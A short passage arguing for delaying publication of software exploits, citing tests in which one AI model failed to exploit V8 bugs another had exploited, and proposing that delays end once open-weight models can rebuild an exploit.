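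The case for publishing exploits is weaker for the hardest ones. In the tests by Kang and colleagues, MiMo never achieved code execution on 16 of the 21 V8 bugs that Mythos Preview had fully exploited. A published exploit for any of those 16 could still save an attacker a great deal of work. A tester can shorten the publication delay once an open-weight model rebuilds the exploit. This would be more accurate than assuming that every exploit loses its value after the same number of months.

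Even a short delay in publishing an exploit can be worthwhile in the first weeks after a patch. Attackers with good models may have their own exploit the day the patch is released, but others will still be waiting for someone to publish one. Each week of delay gives owners more time to update their systems before this second group can attack.
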